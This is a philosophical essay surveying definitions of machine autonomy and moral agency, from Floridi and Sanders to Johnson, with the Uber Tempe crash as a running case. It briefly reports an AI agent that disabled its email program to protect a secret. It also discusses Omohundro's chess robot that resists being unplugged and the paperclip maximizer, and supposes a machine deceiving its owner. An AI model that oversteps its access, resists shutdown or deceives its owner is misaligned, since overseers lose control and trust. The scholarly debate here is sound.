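For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two carers, H and W, who monitor hospital patients, make flexible decisions and revise their methods based on experience. H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but readers cannot tell which is which from the description. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who cannot tell the carers apart should accept both as moral agents.

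The argument is weaker than it looks, because the description leaves out the features we would use to tell them apart. Wax fruit and real fruit can look the same in a photograph, though only the real fruit is edible. Deborah Johnson argues that computers are not moral agents because they have no intentions of their own. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody can observe intentions directly, and that they matter only at a second stage, when we ask whether an agent deserves blame.

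They judge whether an agent is good or evil by a threshold. Someone chooses a quantity that can be calculated from the observable features and sets a tolerance for it. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the tolerance, and evil if any action exceeds it. For an email filter, the quantity might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. A filter that missorts 12 messages in 1,000 is evil at a tolerance of 1 percent and good at 2 percent.

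People set the tolerance by ethical judgement, so the threshold measures a machine against a moral standard but does not supply one. Floridi even applies it to Menace, though he admits the example is somewhat contrived. In his example, a version of Menace sold as a computer game would behave unethically if it still lost after a reasonable period of learning, because players would win too easily and the game might fail in the market. Most people would call that a bad product rather than an unethical one.

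Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for good or evil if it is the source. To be responsible, it must also have the relevant intentions, so that praise or blame makes sense. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child is accountable for the rescue, although for the dog the search is a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother after trying to avoid both, so he was accountable but not responsible.

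In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma uses "accountable" and "morally responsible" as equivalents. He thinks that anything subject to moral standards is accountable under them. His dispute with Floridi and Sanders is partly verbal, since accountability in their sense is close to what we called causal responsibility in the Tempe crash. But Floridi and Sanders also expect practical benefits from separating accountability from responsibility. We could stop searching for a guilty person when there isn't one, and could censure the machine by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Engineers already do all of this to faulty machines without calling them moral agents, so the practical gain seems small.

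The Tempe car would probably not have been accountable even in this thin sense. It was interactive, and it was autonomous because its own clock ended its one-second delay. But the NTSB described no way in which the car changed its rules on the road, and Uber's engineers rewrote them after the crash. Floridi and Sanders also allow organisations to be agents. Viewed as a whole, Uber's testing programme, including its engineers, did change its rules in response to the crash, so it was an agent that could be accountable for Herzberg's death.

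### Whose level counts

Very simple things can pass these tests. Floridi and Sanders give the example of SmartPaint, a coating that changes its electrical properties when a structure vibrates in ways that may cause fractures. If we measure only the electrical properties, they change for no visible reason, so the paint counts as autonomous. If we also measure the vibrations, it counts as an agent, because it adapts to them. If we add a model of how the paint works, we see that the vibrations fully determine its changes, and it no longer counts as an agent. A warning about a cracking bridge can save lives, so the paint would apparently be a moral agent if we measured both the electrical properties and the vibrations but didn't have the model.

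At the first level, the paint counts as autonomous because we don't know about the vibrations. This is awkward for a definition that is meant to describe the paint. Floridi replies that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level, and that a larger class of moral agents is an acceptable drawback. The SmartPaint example suggests that this drawback is more serious than he thinks.

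A critic could also object that the level of abstraction can be chosen to suit the answer. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises both the three criteria and the use of thresholds to turn systems into moral agents. Floridi replies that the choice of level is not arbitrary, because we can rank levels by how informative they are and how well they explain what a system does. This defence works against careless choices, but the level that best explains Menace's play includes the beads and the instructions, and at that level Menace is not an agent. Floridi answers that users of commercial software cannot read the code, so a level that hides it is the appropriate one for them.

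*The ethics of designing artificial agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) starts from the fact that designers can read the code. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf picture an artificial agent as controlled by a table, and compare how the agent looks to a user and to its designer. If the agent cannot modify its table, the designer sees that it only does what the table prescribes. It is then not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argue that even when an agent can modify its whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, its designer keeps a strong moral responsibility.

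A functionalist can reply that the same treatment would deny agency to people too. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, defends a position close to Floridi and Sanders's. In a later version of the article, Sullins writes that at a low enough level of abstraction, an observer sees only the mechanical operations of our bodies and cannot credit even us with agency. But this level is only hypothetical for human beings, whereas Menace's designers work at it and can change what they find there.

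Floridi holds that the creators of artificial agents have special responsibilities, so he can accept much of what Grodzinsky and colleagues say about designers. They disagree about whether the machine is also a moral agent.

### Sullins's three tests

Sullins considers a robot a moral agent if, at a reasonable level of abstraction, it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional and it is in a position of responsibility. It does not necessarily have to be a person.

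Sullins uses "autonomous" in the engineers' sense, to mean that no other agent or user directly controls the robot. This excludes telerobots, whose operators control them from a distance and also supply the moral reasoning. Sullins accepts that bacteria, computer viruses and simple robots are autonomous in this sense, and he concludes that autonomy alone is not enough. This answers the complaint that trivial systems pass, but it means that most cases depend on his other two tests.

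It can also be unclear which robots pass the first test. Sullins lists NASA's Mars rovers as telerobots, whereas Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, says that the Pathfinder mission's robot had to be highly autonomous because nobody could control it in real time. Both descriptions are fair, since people on Earth chose the tasks and the rover carried them out between messages. The test needs a rule about how long a gap in control has to be for a robot to pass.

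A robot passes the second test if its behaviour is so complex that we have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. It passes the third if we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to somebody. Sullins's example is a robot nurse that acts as if it believed it had a duty to care for its patients. The belief may be only apparent, as long as it guides how the robot solves moral problems. He says no existing machine can do this, although he also calls the modest robots of his day moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction.

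Selmer Bringsjord objects that robots only do what people program them to do. His laboratory's robot PERI can hold a globe, which represents doing right, or drop it, which represents doing wrong. Its program determines which it does, and adding a random element would only replace the programmer's choice with chance. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human choices too, so this argument would also rule out people as moral agents. His reply does not show that PERI could reconsider its programming. Accounts based on self-legislation require that ability, but Sullins does not think a moral agent needs it.

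The second test has the same weakness as Floridi and Sanders's levels, because the explanation we need depends on what we know. A patient may need to mention a robot nurse's intentions to explain its behavior, while the engineer who wrote its program can easily explain it without them.

### Autonomy and sensitivity to values

In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) treat autonomy mainly as the reason machines need ethics. They call the software that controlled the autonomous systems of their time "ethically blind" because it did no explicit moral reasoning. They argue that as machines do more by themselves, designers should make them able to take moral considerations into account.

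Wallach and Allen plot autonomy against sensitivity to values. Yale Scientific explains Wallach's version of the two dimensions with everyday objects. Autonomy is what a thing has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity depends on what information it can use in its decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat can turn on a furnace or a fan and is sensitive to temperature. A program that advises doctors about consent but cannot act on its advice would be high on sensitivity and low on autonomy.

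The simplest machines on the chart have operational morality: their designers and users make all the morally important decisions. A machine has functional morality if it can itself assess and respond to some moral features of a situation. Full moral agency, the kind we attribute to responsible adults, is at the far end. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, thought the prospect of machines following moral principles, let alone understanding them, was remote. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, also doubts that machines will achieve full moral competence, but thinks they may perform adequately in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less.

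Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, develop the chart by asking whether designers secure good behaviour by restricting a machine's autonomy or by relying on it. They take the terms "implicit" and "explicit" from James Moor's classification of ethical agents. For example, a robotic floor cleaner might be able to push a toddler down the stairs. If the manufacturer can guarantee that it never will, the cleaner is only implicitly ethical. It is explicitly ethical if nobody can guarantee this but the best theory of its behaviour predicts that it will generally avoid such accidents. Autonomy here means unpredictability, so a manufacturer who proves the cleaner perfectly safe also, oddly, shows that it is not an explicit ethical agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept this because they think a guarantee is impossible in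 an open environment such as a family home.

People who build ethical machines seem to manage without agreeing on what autonomy means. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reviewed 48 such machines and avoided the term "autonomous moral agent", partly because "autonomous" meant different things in different systems. They also left degrees of autonomy out of their classification, noting that the machines' designers rarely discussed them.

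### A thermostat and an AI agent

We can compare the three accounts by applying them to an ordinary thermostat on a hospital ward and to the AI agent in *Agents of Chaos* that disabled its email program to protect a secret. The thermostat could harm a patient if it failed. Many AI agents could also cause harm if they failed, because ordinary users let them control passwords and credit cards, as Bryson complains in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*.

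| Account | What autonomy means | Thermostat | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Changing state without a stimulus | Not autonomous; not an agent | Autonomous; a moral agent to its owner, but not to an engineer who sees the whole system |
| Sullins | Being under nobody's direct control | Autonomous; fails the other two tests | Autonomous; seems intentional; doubtful on responsibility |
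| Wallach and Allen | What the machine has the power to do | A little autonomy; operational morality at most | Much more autonomy; limited functional morality |

The AI agent takes many steps after a single request, so it changes state without a new stimulus. It can also rewrite its operating instructions, and an owner watching it for two weeks could see its rules of conduct change. An engineer would instead see a fixed language model that receives the rewritten instructions as part of its input, just as Menace's instructions stay fixed while its beads change.

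We naturally explain the agent's behaviour by saying that it wanted to keep the secret, which satisfies Sullins's second test. The third test is harder because the agent acted as if it owed somebody secrecy but was careless about the result, so we can explain what it did without assuming a sense of duty. In Wallach and Allen's terms, it responded to one moral consideration and neglected others.

None of the accounts classifies the thermostat as a moral agent, although they differ on whether it is autonomous. All of them classify the AI agent as autonomous but differ on whether it is a moral agent. In both cases, whether the system counts as a moral agent depends on something other than autonomy. This fits *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung 2025), which lists autonomy and acting for reasons as separate dimensions of agency.

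### Data without understanding

Stahl objects that a computer cannot be a moral agent because it processes data without grasping what the data mean. If I push an old lady off the pavement into the street, we cannot judge the act until we know more. I may have been saving her from a reckless skater, she may have asked me to do it, or I may have wanted a lorry to hit her. Countless other facts could matter, such as whether a bird startled me, and Stahl argues that no algorithm can decide in advance which are relevant. People can decide because they share a social world in which such acts have a meaning.

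He also rejects the idea that good effects are enough to make a machine moral. If they were, a working water tap would be moral whenever it increased total happiness. The tap also meets Floridi and Sanders's condition that an agent be able to cause good or evil, and they exclude it only by requiring interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as well. These three properties have nothing to do with morality, so it is hard to see why adding them should turn a cause of good into a moral agent.

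Stahl uses the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. A machine passes if people who discuss morality with it cannot reliably tell it from a human being. Stahl thought it improbable that a computer would pass any time soon, because it would have to take part in using and developing a language. Language models can now discuss the old lady fluently and ask about the skater, so conversation is a poorer guide to the difference he had in mind than it was in 2004. The agent that disabled its email illustrates his other point, that passing the test would show only that a machine reasons convincingly about morality and would be little evidence of how it acts.

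Functionalists can grant that artificial agents lack understanding but deny that it matters at this stage. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, extended his position to ChatGPT and similar systems. A lecture announcement from Moritz College of Law, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, summarizes his view that these systems act effectively and have serious consequences without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Stahl agrees with Floridi and Sanders that ascriptions of responsibility depend on the level of abstraction, and he allows that there may be good reasons to hold computers responsible even if they are not moral agents.

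Carrigan's *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (2023) answers Floridi from the designer's point of view. It argues that ChatGPT does not improve by itself, because firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents Without Agency* (2025) adds that developers may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, since this can shift blame from companies to opaque neural networks. Floridi's theory does not excuse the companies, but it makes whether a model counts as an agent depend on what observers can see. A company that keeps its code and training methods secret therefore leaves its customers at the level of abstraction where the machine looks most like an agent.

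## Stricter definitions: self-given laws, self-chosen goals and personal history

A swinging pendulum is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, and a bacterium is autonomous in Sullins's. Other philosophers think definitions this easy to satisfy leave out what we value about autonomy in people. Some require a machine to act on laws it gives itself, or to choose its own goals. Others look at how it acquired its values, and on that view a machine might lack autonomy no matter how capable it was.

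### Self-given laws

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, complain that AI researchers usually equate autonomy with independence. On that definition, a care robot that cooked its owner's cat for dinner might be acting autonomously. They compare this to a child who answers that 2 + 2 is 5 and insists that this is his autonomous choice. They think an autonomous choice needs a rational basis, and that having one already commits the agent to ethics. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

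1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. Therefore, an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The first premise lets an action have a physical cause as well as a reason. A hiccup has only a cause, but if I hold my breath to stop the hiccups, I have a reason, even though something in my brain also causes me to do it. In an earlier, solo-authored version of the article, Hooker (2018) imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. If the robot can routinely give answers like this, she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she could predict everything it does from its program.

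The third premise rests on the idea that if a reason justifies an action for me, it justifies the action for anyone in the same position. Hooker and Kim derive a test from this idea, the generalisation principle, which requires that I can rationally believe my reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted as I do.

Suppose a self-driving ambulance uses its siren on routine trips so that patients arrive sooner. If every ambulance did this for the same reason, other drivers would learn to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. The plan fails the test because it would not work if everyone followed it.

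A designer might try to avoid this by writing a separate rule for each route and each hour of the day. Each rule would pass the test, because it would apply so rarely that drivers would not change their habits even if every ambulance followed it. Hooker and Kim reply that the designer must test the general reason behind the rules, which is still to save time on routine trips. If a neural network decides when to use the siren, the designer has to work out what would happen if every ambulance obeyed that network. A truly autonomous ambulance would have to do this reasoning itself.

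The third premise is the weakest. We often explain a con artist's lie by his reasons, saying that he wanted the money and expected his victim to believe him. His plan would fail if everyone lied for money, but not everyone does, and his reasons still explain his lie. Hooker and Kim would answer that in deciding to lie he also decides that everyone should, and so contradicts himself. But the con artist can deny that he is deciding anything for other people. Even if the test shows that his reasons don't justify the lie, they may still explain it.

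Even if the argument succeeds, it offers less protection than the title suggests. On this account, a lie told for convenience is mere behaviour, like a hiccup, rather than an autonomous action. People are capable of autonomous action but often fall short of it, and a machine might too. A company could set out to build a truly autonomous machine and learn that it had failed only when the machine started lying. Hooker and Kim say they are offering a better concept of autonomy, which has to come before the engineering. Hooker also suggests that ethics would do better without the notion of responsibility.

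Uber's one-second braking delay would probably pass the generalisation test. Its purpose was to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, and it would still achieve that if every self-driving car delayed braking for the same reason. Hooker and Kim's second principle forbids a plan if the agent is rationally bound to believe that it interferes with someone else's plan. Herzberg was carrying out her plan to cross the road when the car killed her. But whether Uber's engineers were rationally bound to expect that interference depends on whether they could reasonably rely on the operator to brake, given what researchers already knew about automation complacency.

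### Whether a Kantian may build a Kantian machine

In 2009 Ryan Tonkens argued that machine ethicists who follow Kant face a problem before they write any code. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If engineers fail to build a machine that is rational and free in Kant's sense, it will always need human direction and will not be a moral agent. If they succeed, they act wrongly, because Kant's supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative, forbids treating a rational being merely as a means. Tonkens thinks engineers do this when they manufacture such a being for their own purposes. To treat it as an end in itself, we would have to give it rights and a status like our own, which he assumes machine ethicists don't want to do.

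He also sees a conflict between Kant and the aims of the field. Machine ethicists fix a machine's conduct with rules so that it always acts ethically, but a Kantian agent must be free to act wrongly. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* similarly argues that the moral law can appear to an agent as an obligation only if the agent could do otherwise. It concludes that we cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral agents, and should want only robots that simulate moral behaviour.

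White accepts that Kantian machines would have to be able to act wrongly, but argues that the categorical imperative requires us to create them rather than forbids it. He also argues that we would owe rights to machines of the right kind. Hooker accepts similar duties. On his view, the owner of an autonomous household robot may not lie to it for convenience, lock it in a closet while she is on holiday or throw it away when she wants a new one.

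These replies remove the contradiction, at least for anyone willing to accept the duties. Kant forbids treating a person merely as a means, so a couple may have a child partly so that someone will take over the farm, provided they also care about her for her own sake and let her choose another career. Engineers could in principle treat a machine in the same way. But few companies would pay to develop a product that they could not sell, switch off or order about, so Tonkens's challenge remains a serious objection to building Kantian machines for use. Hooker and Kim do not claim that anyone should build truly autonomous machines. Until someone does, they would apply their ethical tests to the designers.

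Their claim that an autonomous machine must be ethical also does not guarantee the perfectly reliable machine that Tonkens says machine ethicists want. It implies that whatever the machine does autonomously is ethical, but does not establish how often the machine will act autonomously.

### Self-chosen goals

An ambulance could pass all of Hooker and Kim's tests while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) thinks this falls short of autonomy, because a fully autonomous agent chooses its own goal or principle of action. He argues that an artificial agent could do this in principle, though he does not claim that anyone can build one today.

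He is arguing against what he calls the finality argument, which he finds in Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on the long-term risks of AI. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every action by how well it serves its final goal, the goal it pursues for its own sake. Replacing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so a rational agent will never do so. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine far more intelligent than people has the goal of making paper clips, and it turns the entire universe into paper clips because nothing it learns gives it a reason to stop.

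Totschnig objects that the finality argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. He says an agent has to interpret its goal, and its interpretation may change as it learns. He borrows Steve Petersen's question of whether something is still a paper clip if the machine has used up all the paper, and everyone who could clip it, to make more of them. Even a technical definition would not settle every such question. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second, so it depends on a scientific theory that might turn out to be wrong. If it did, the definition would puzzle us, much as we would be puzzled if someone told us to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things released.

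This shows that a machine might act in ways its designers never expected. Totschnig concludes that such reinterpretation is, for all practical purposes, full autonomy. That conclusion seems hasty, because a judge who works out how an old statute applies to a new technology may surprise the people who wrote it while still applying their law.

Totschnig's other argument is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals that it considered valid. He regards this as incontrovertible, but the argument assumes that what the machine understands about goals will also move it to act. An atheist scholar may know which foods a religion forbids, and why, and eat them anyway. A machine could likewise know that its goal had no justification and keep pursuing it.

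It is also unclear what standard the machine would use to judge its goals. If it uses values it already has, those values function as a final goal. Totschnig answers that philosophers have proposed four main sources of value: the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual will. Whichever source is the right one, he expects a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values there. The machine would still have to care about the values it finds.

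The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to him the same year in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020). She agrees that the finality argument fails, but for a different reason: it assumes a perfect reasoner. No machine can predict all the effects of its actions, so it might change its own goal by mistake. A machine with little time or an unreliable model of the world might also do better to use some other method than choosing the action it calculates to be best, and it may then sometimes change its goal deliberately. A change made by mistake would not make the machine autonomous, just as a head injury that alters a person's values does not make her better at governing herself.

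Dennis also doubts that a fixed goal rules out full autonomy. She imagines a machine that makes paper clips until there are enough, then makes something else because its higher aim is to serve humanity. She expects Totschnig to object that the higher aim stays fixed. But most people would call this machine fully autonomous, and she sees no obvious reason they would be wrong.

A machine that changes its final goal at random is easy to build, but nobody would say that it governs itself. It must change its goal for a reason, which is harder because the reason has to come from something it already accepts. This is coherent if the machine has several values and no single goal at the top. A woman may give up a political career because of what it does to her family, and years later decide that she owes her family less than she thought. She uses some of her values to revise others, and any of them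 can be revised. Defenders of the finality argument say that people change direction in this way because evolution gave us badly organised minds. They may be right that a mind like hers is not fully rational in their sense, but in that case an agent can be fully autonomous without that kind of rationality.

In *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Wheeler asks what a machine would need to develop goals that diverge dangerously from ours. He starts with three aspects of control that Margaret Boden identified in the 1990s. The first is how far the machine's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. The second is how far those mechanisms arise within the machine instead of following an outside design. Wheeler illustrates this with a simulated flock of birds that steers round obstacles although no program directs the flock as a whole. Each bird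 only stays close to its neighbours without crowding them and matches their speed. The third aspect is how far the machine can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them. All three come in degrees, so a machine can be more autonomous in one respect than in another.

Wheeler thinks that full autonomy also requires a machine to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. He admits that it is hard to say what makes a plan the machine's own, or whether the machine would have to be conscious. He therefore suggests first asking an easier question, whether a machine could add new values and desires to the ones that govern it. Some researchers think that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities when new evidence arrives, and AI systems already use that method. But Bayesian inference is a way to work out how strongly to believe something.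 To use it on values, we would first have to say what counts as evidence that something is worth wanting, and philosophers disagree about that.

Wheeler and Totschnig draw different lessons about safety. Wheeler suggests that a machine able to revise its plans and reflect on how its actions affect people might do less accidental harm than today's systems, provided it also understood and empathised with us. Totschnig sees no reason to fear a paper clip machine, or to hope that we could keep a highly intelligent machine under our control. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's article, says that writers warn one another against projecting the wrong image of human intelligence onto future AI, and then project what they take to be the right one. He asks whether projecting the right image is a sensible aim at all.

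### How the machine got its values

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot might lack autonomy because of its history, even if it were conscious, had emotions and could reflect critically on its values. They grant robots these capacities because roboticists can respond to any claim that robots lack a capacity moral agents need by promising it in a future model.

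They rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds now match in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's past.

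Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on a value that it did not arrange to have and cannot give up.
3. Engineers have to build some values into a robot, because without any it would do nothing, not even learn, and the robot cannot give these values up.
4. Therefore, the robot is neither autonomous nor responsible when it acts on them.

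The argument applies to robots that learn. Engineers often train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a robot adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The robot may learn to do things nobody foresaw, but the engineers decided what earns points.

Sullins's reply to Bringsjord, that outside influences shape people too, seems to apply here. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that such influence does not by itself destroy autonomy, and that the kind of influence matters. They describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. His upbringing does not stop him from questioning those values after some years of killing, and he ends up as a peace activist.

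Unlike Beth, whose considered values the brainwashers bypassed, a robot on the assembly line has no judgement to bypass. In this respect it is more like a newborn baby. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with values that it can never give up, and he counts those values as compelled even though the agent had no earlier judgement to bypass. Whether the robot's starting values are compelled therefore depends on whether it can later give them up.

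Hakli and Mäkelä assume that a robot can't give up the values it was given, which is hard to reconcile with their concession that it can reflect critically on its values and adopt those it thinks best supported. They could reply that at least one basic value must stay fixed to keep the robot going, but the same may be true of us. Most people could not stop minding pain, however long they reflected on it, and nobody arranged to have that aversion. It came from evolution, which is not an agent, but Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compelled value need not be one. If a single fixed value from outside is enough to undermine autonomy, hardly anyone is autonomous.

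They could argue instead that the difference is one of degree. Our inborn drives are broad and often conflict, so they leave us free to become mercenaries or peace activists, whereas a warehouse robot's score may leave it nothing to decide except its route. That is a good reason to deny autonomy to the warehouse robot, but it would not apply to a robot given only a few broad drives, such as curiosity and a liking for company, and raised over many years among people who encouraged it to question what they taught it. The distinction between values that an agent can reconsider and values that it can't is real, but there could be both machines and people on each side of it.

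### Why present systems might fall short

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) combine several of these requirements and ask whether existing AI systems meet them. They distinguish basic agency from full autonomy. A bacterium has basic agency because it swims towards food and away from poison, constantly adjusting to survive. Full autonomy requires an agent to set its own goals, to have a real choice and to reflect critically on its values. To show that having options isn't enough for real choice, they cite Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can only decide whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

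The agent's values must also be its own, and not the result of manipulation or oppression. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because developers impose values on a system through its training and the system has no means of criticising those values.

Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They argue that these systems pursue objectives set by people, respond to prompts instead of acting by themselves, and cannot learn from experience as it happens. Their contrast with the bacterium is awkward, because a bacterium did not choose its objective either. They would probably answer that a bacterium acts to keep itself alive, so its goal matters to it in a way that a chatbot's task does not matter to the chatbot. That difference is plausible, but it concerns whether a system has anything at stake, not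 how rigid its programming is.

The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied in 2026 could rewrite their own operating instructions, so it would be misleading to call them static. One agent improvised by disabling its email program to protect a secret, which counts against the claim that such systems only follow a fixed routine.

However, the agents' reliance on their owners' instructions supports Formosa and colleagues. Even the agent with the secret improvised only the means to a goal that came from somebody else. An agent that can edit its instructions could in principle replace its goals, but Shapira and colleagues describe no agent that asked whether its values were good and changed them for that reason. Their agents weaken the case against basic agency much more than the case against full autonomy.

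Formosa and colleagues do not rule out that a future machine could weigh moral considerations in many new situations without being conscious. They think such a machine might be a limited kind of moral agent. They believe that only conscious beings can be wronged, so they would not count it as a moral patient.

### Discovery or stipulation

| Account | What autonomy requires | Whether a machine could have it |
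|---|---|---|
| Hooker and Kim | Acting on reasons coherent enough to pass ethical tests | Possibly, but perhaps only in limited areas such as driving |
| Tonkens's Kant | Rationality and freedom, including the freedom to act wrongly | Even if it could, building it would be wrong |
| Totschnig | Deciding one's own final goal | Yes, if it had a general understanding of the world |
| Wheeler | Boden's three kinds of control, and a life-plan of one's own | In principle, and by degrees |
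| Hakli and Mäkelä | The right capacities, and values that nothing outside the agent compelled | Not if it cannot give up the values that engineers built in |
| Formosa and colleagues | Setting one's own goals, real choice and critical reflection on one's own values | Present systems do not; limited moral agency may be possible later |

Anyone who adopts one of these definitions can conclude that today's machines are not autonomous, but an engineer may suspect that the philosopher has won the argument by redefining the word. Zoologists similarly narrowed the meaning of "fish", which people had long used for anything that swims in the sea, to exclude whales. Anatomists had discovered that whales breathe air and suckle their young, but excluding them was a choice about what the word should mean. Zoologists had a good reason for that choice, since whales have far more in common with other mammals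 than with cod.

We can likewise find out whether a driving system can revise its goals, or whether a language model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its behaviour, but whether to call a machine without these abilities autonomous is a choice about how to use the word. Choosing a strict definition that excludes such machines needs a reason beyond the fact that they fail the test, and the choice is better justified in some accounts than in others.

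Hakli and Mäkelä have a reason for their definition that does not depend on machines. Many people would hesitate to blame Beth for neglecting her friends after she was brainwashed, and her history explains why. Their definition would be arbitrary only if they applied it more strictly to robots than to people. Totschnig relies mostly on the philosophical meaning of "autonomy", which engineers are free to ignore, but his claim that a machine could change its final goal would matter just as much under another name. Hooker and Kim's claim that autonomous machines must be ethical depends the most on their definition. If a machine deceived its owner for convenience, they could keep the claim by saying that the machine had not acted autonomously.

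## The case against building machine ethics on autonomy

Engineers keep using "autonomous" in their own sense even when philosophers defend a stricter one, so machine ethics has to work with both. Some critics think the field should no longer start from the word. They complain that readers confuse its two senses, that it draws attention away from the people behind a machine, and that it refers to nothing definite in the machine itself. They also complain that it brings in the dispute about free will and leads researchers to look for artificial moral agents when they could be making machines safer. A better word would answer some of these complaints, but the ones that count against autonomy as the field's organising concept would remain whatever word we used.

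### Moral entities that are not moral agents

Much of this criticism comes from Deborah Johnson and her co-authors. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, objected to a debate in which it seemed that either computers are moral agents or morality does not apply to them at all. She thinks computers are moral entities, because they have a moral character we can evaluate, but not moral agents.

She compares computers with the conditions that philosophers of action usually set for behaviour that we can judge morally:

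1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on a being that it can help or harm.

Suppose a hospital computer sends a signal that turns off a patient's life support. Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions, and this one does, since a change inside it causes the signal and the signal harms the patient. But it does not meet the first condition, because it has no mental states. Johnson argues that even if we described some of its states as mental, none would be an intention to act, because such an intention can only come from an agent's freedom.

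A falling rock can also kill a patient, but nobody evaluates the rock. Johnson says that a computer, unlike a rock, has a kind of intentionality because people made it to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. She wants us to evaluate the designer, the machine and the user together. In the hospital case, we would ask why the designer let a single signal turn off life support, whether the software checks before sending that signal, and what the user was trying to do.

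Johnson therefore disagrees with Floridi and Sanders, who hold that a machine can be a moral agent at one level of abstraction and not at another. She replies that any level that leaves out the people who design and use a machine is irrelevant to whether the machine is a moral agent. She considers even "the computer" an abstraction, because computers exist and work only within sociotechnical systems, which include the people, habits and institutions around them.

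In a 2014 chapter, Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguished three kinds of agency, which Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, describes.

| Kind of agency | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Contributing to an outcome together with people | A system that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way |
| Acting for someone | Doing a task on a person's behalf, within limits that people set | A program that trades shares for a client |
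| Autonomous | Choosing freely how to act | An adult human being |

A machine that acts for someone can do the same job as a person without having the same moral position. In an earlier article with Keith Miller, Johnson compares a traffic light with a police officer directing traffic. Both signal when drivers should stop, but only the officer can answer for a bad decision.

Tollon gives automatic emergency braking as an example of a morally important task that drivers delegate to a machine. In Tempe, Uber took this task from Volvo's system and gave it partly to its own software and partly to the operator. We can describe that change and ask whether it was reasonable without deciding whether either system was autonomous.

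### Two senses in one argument

Tollon reports that Johnson and Noorman would let engineers keep calling machines autonomous if they made clear which sense they meant. Johnson and Noorman worry about people confusing the senses, and Funk and Coeckelbergh also warn against this. The following argument makes that mistake: autonomous beings are responsible for what they do, the Uber car was autonomous, and therefore the car was responsible for Herzberg's death. The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is plausible only for moral autonomy and the second only for engineering autonomy.

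Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, think the public makes this mistake all the time. They say that people who don't know how computers work hear that a machine is autonomous and imagine something that has free will and its own interests, and that no programming could control. Johnson and Verdicchio accuse some researchers of encouraging this, including Steve Omohundro, who imagined a chess-playing robot that kills the person trying to unplug it and robs banks to pay for chess books. They object that he gives the robot a human drive for self-protection, which a real robot would have only if people programmed it in.

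Omohundro argues that a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged because it could not play chess once unplugged. His argument is about goals and the means to them, and it would be just as strong or weak if he had called the robot "automatic", so it is a poor example of confusion about the word "autonomous".

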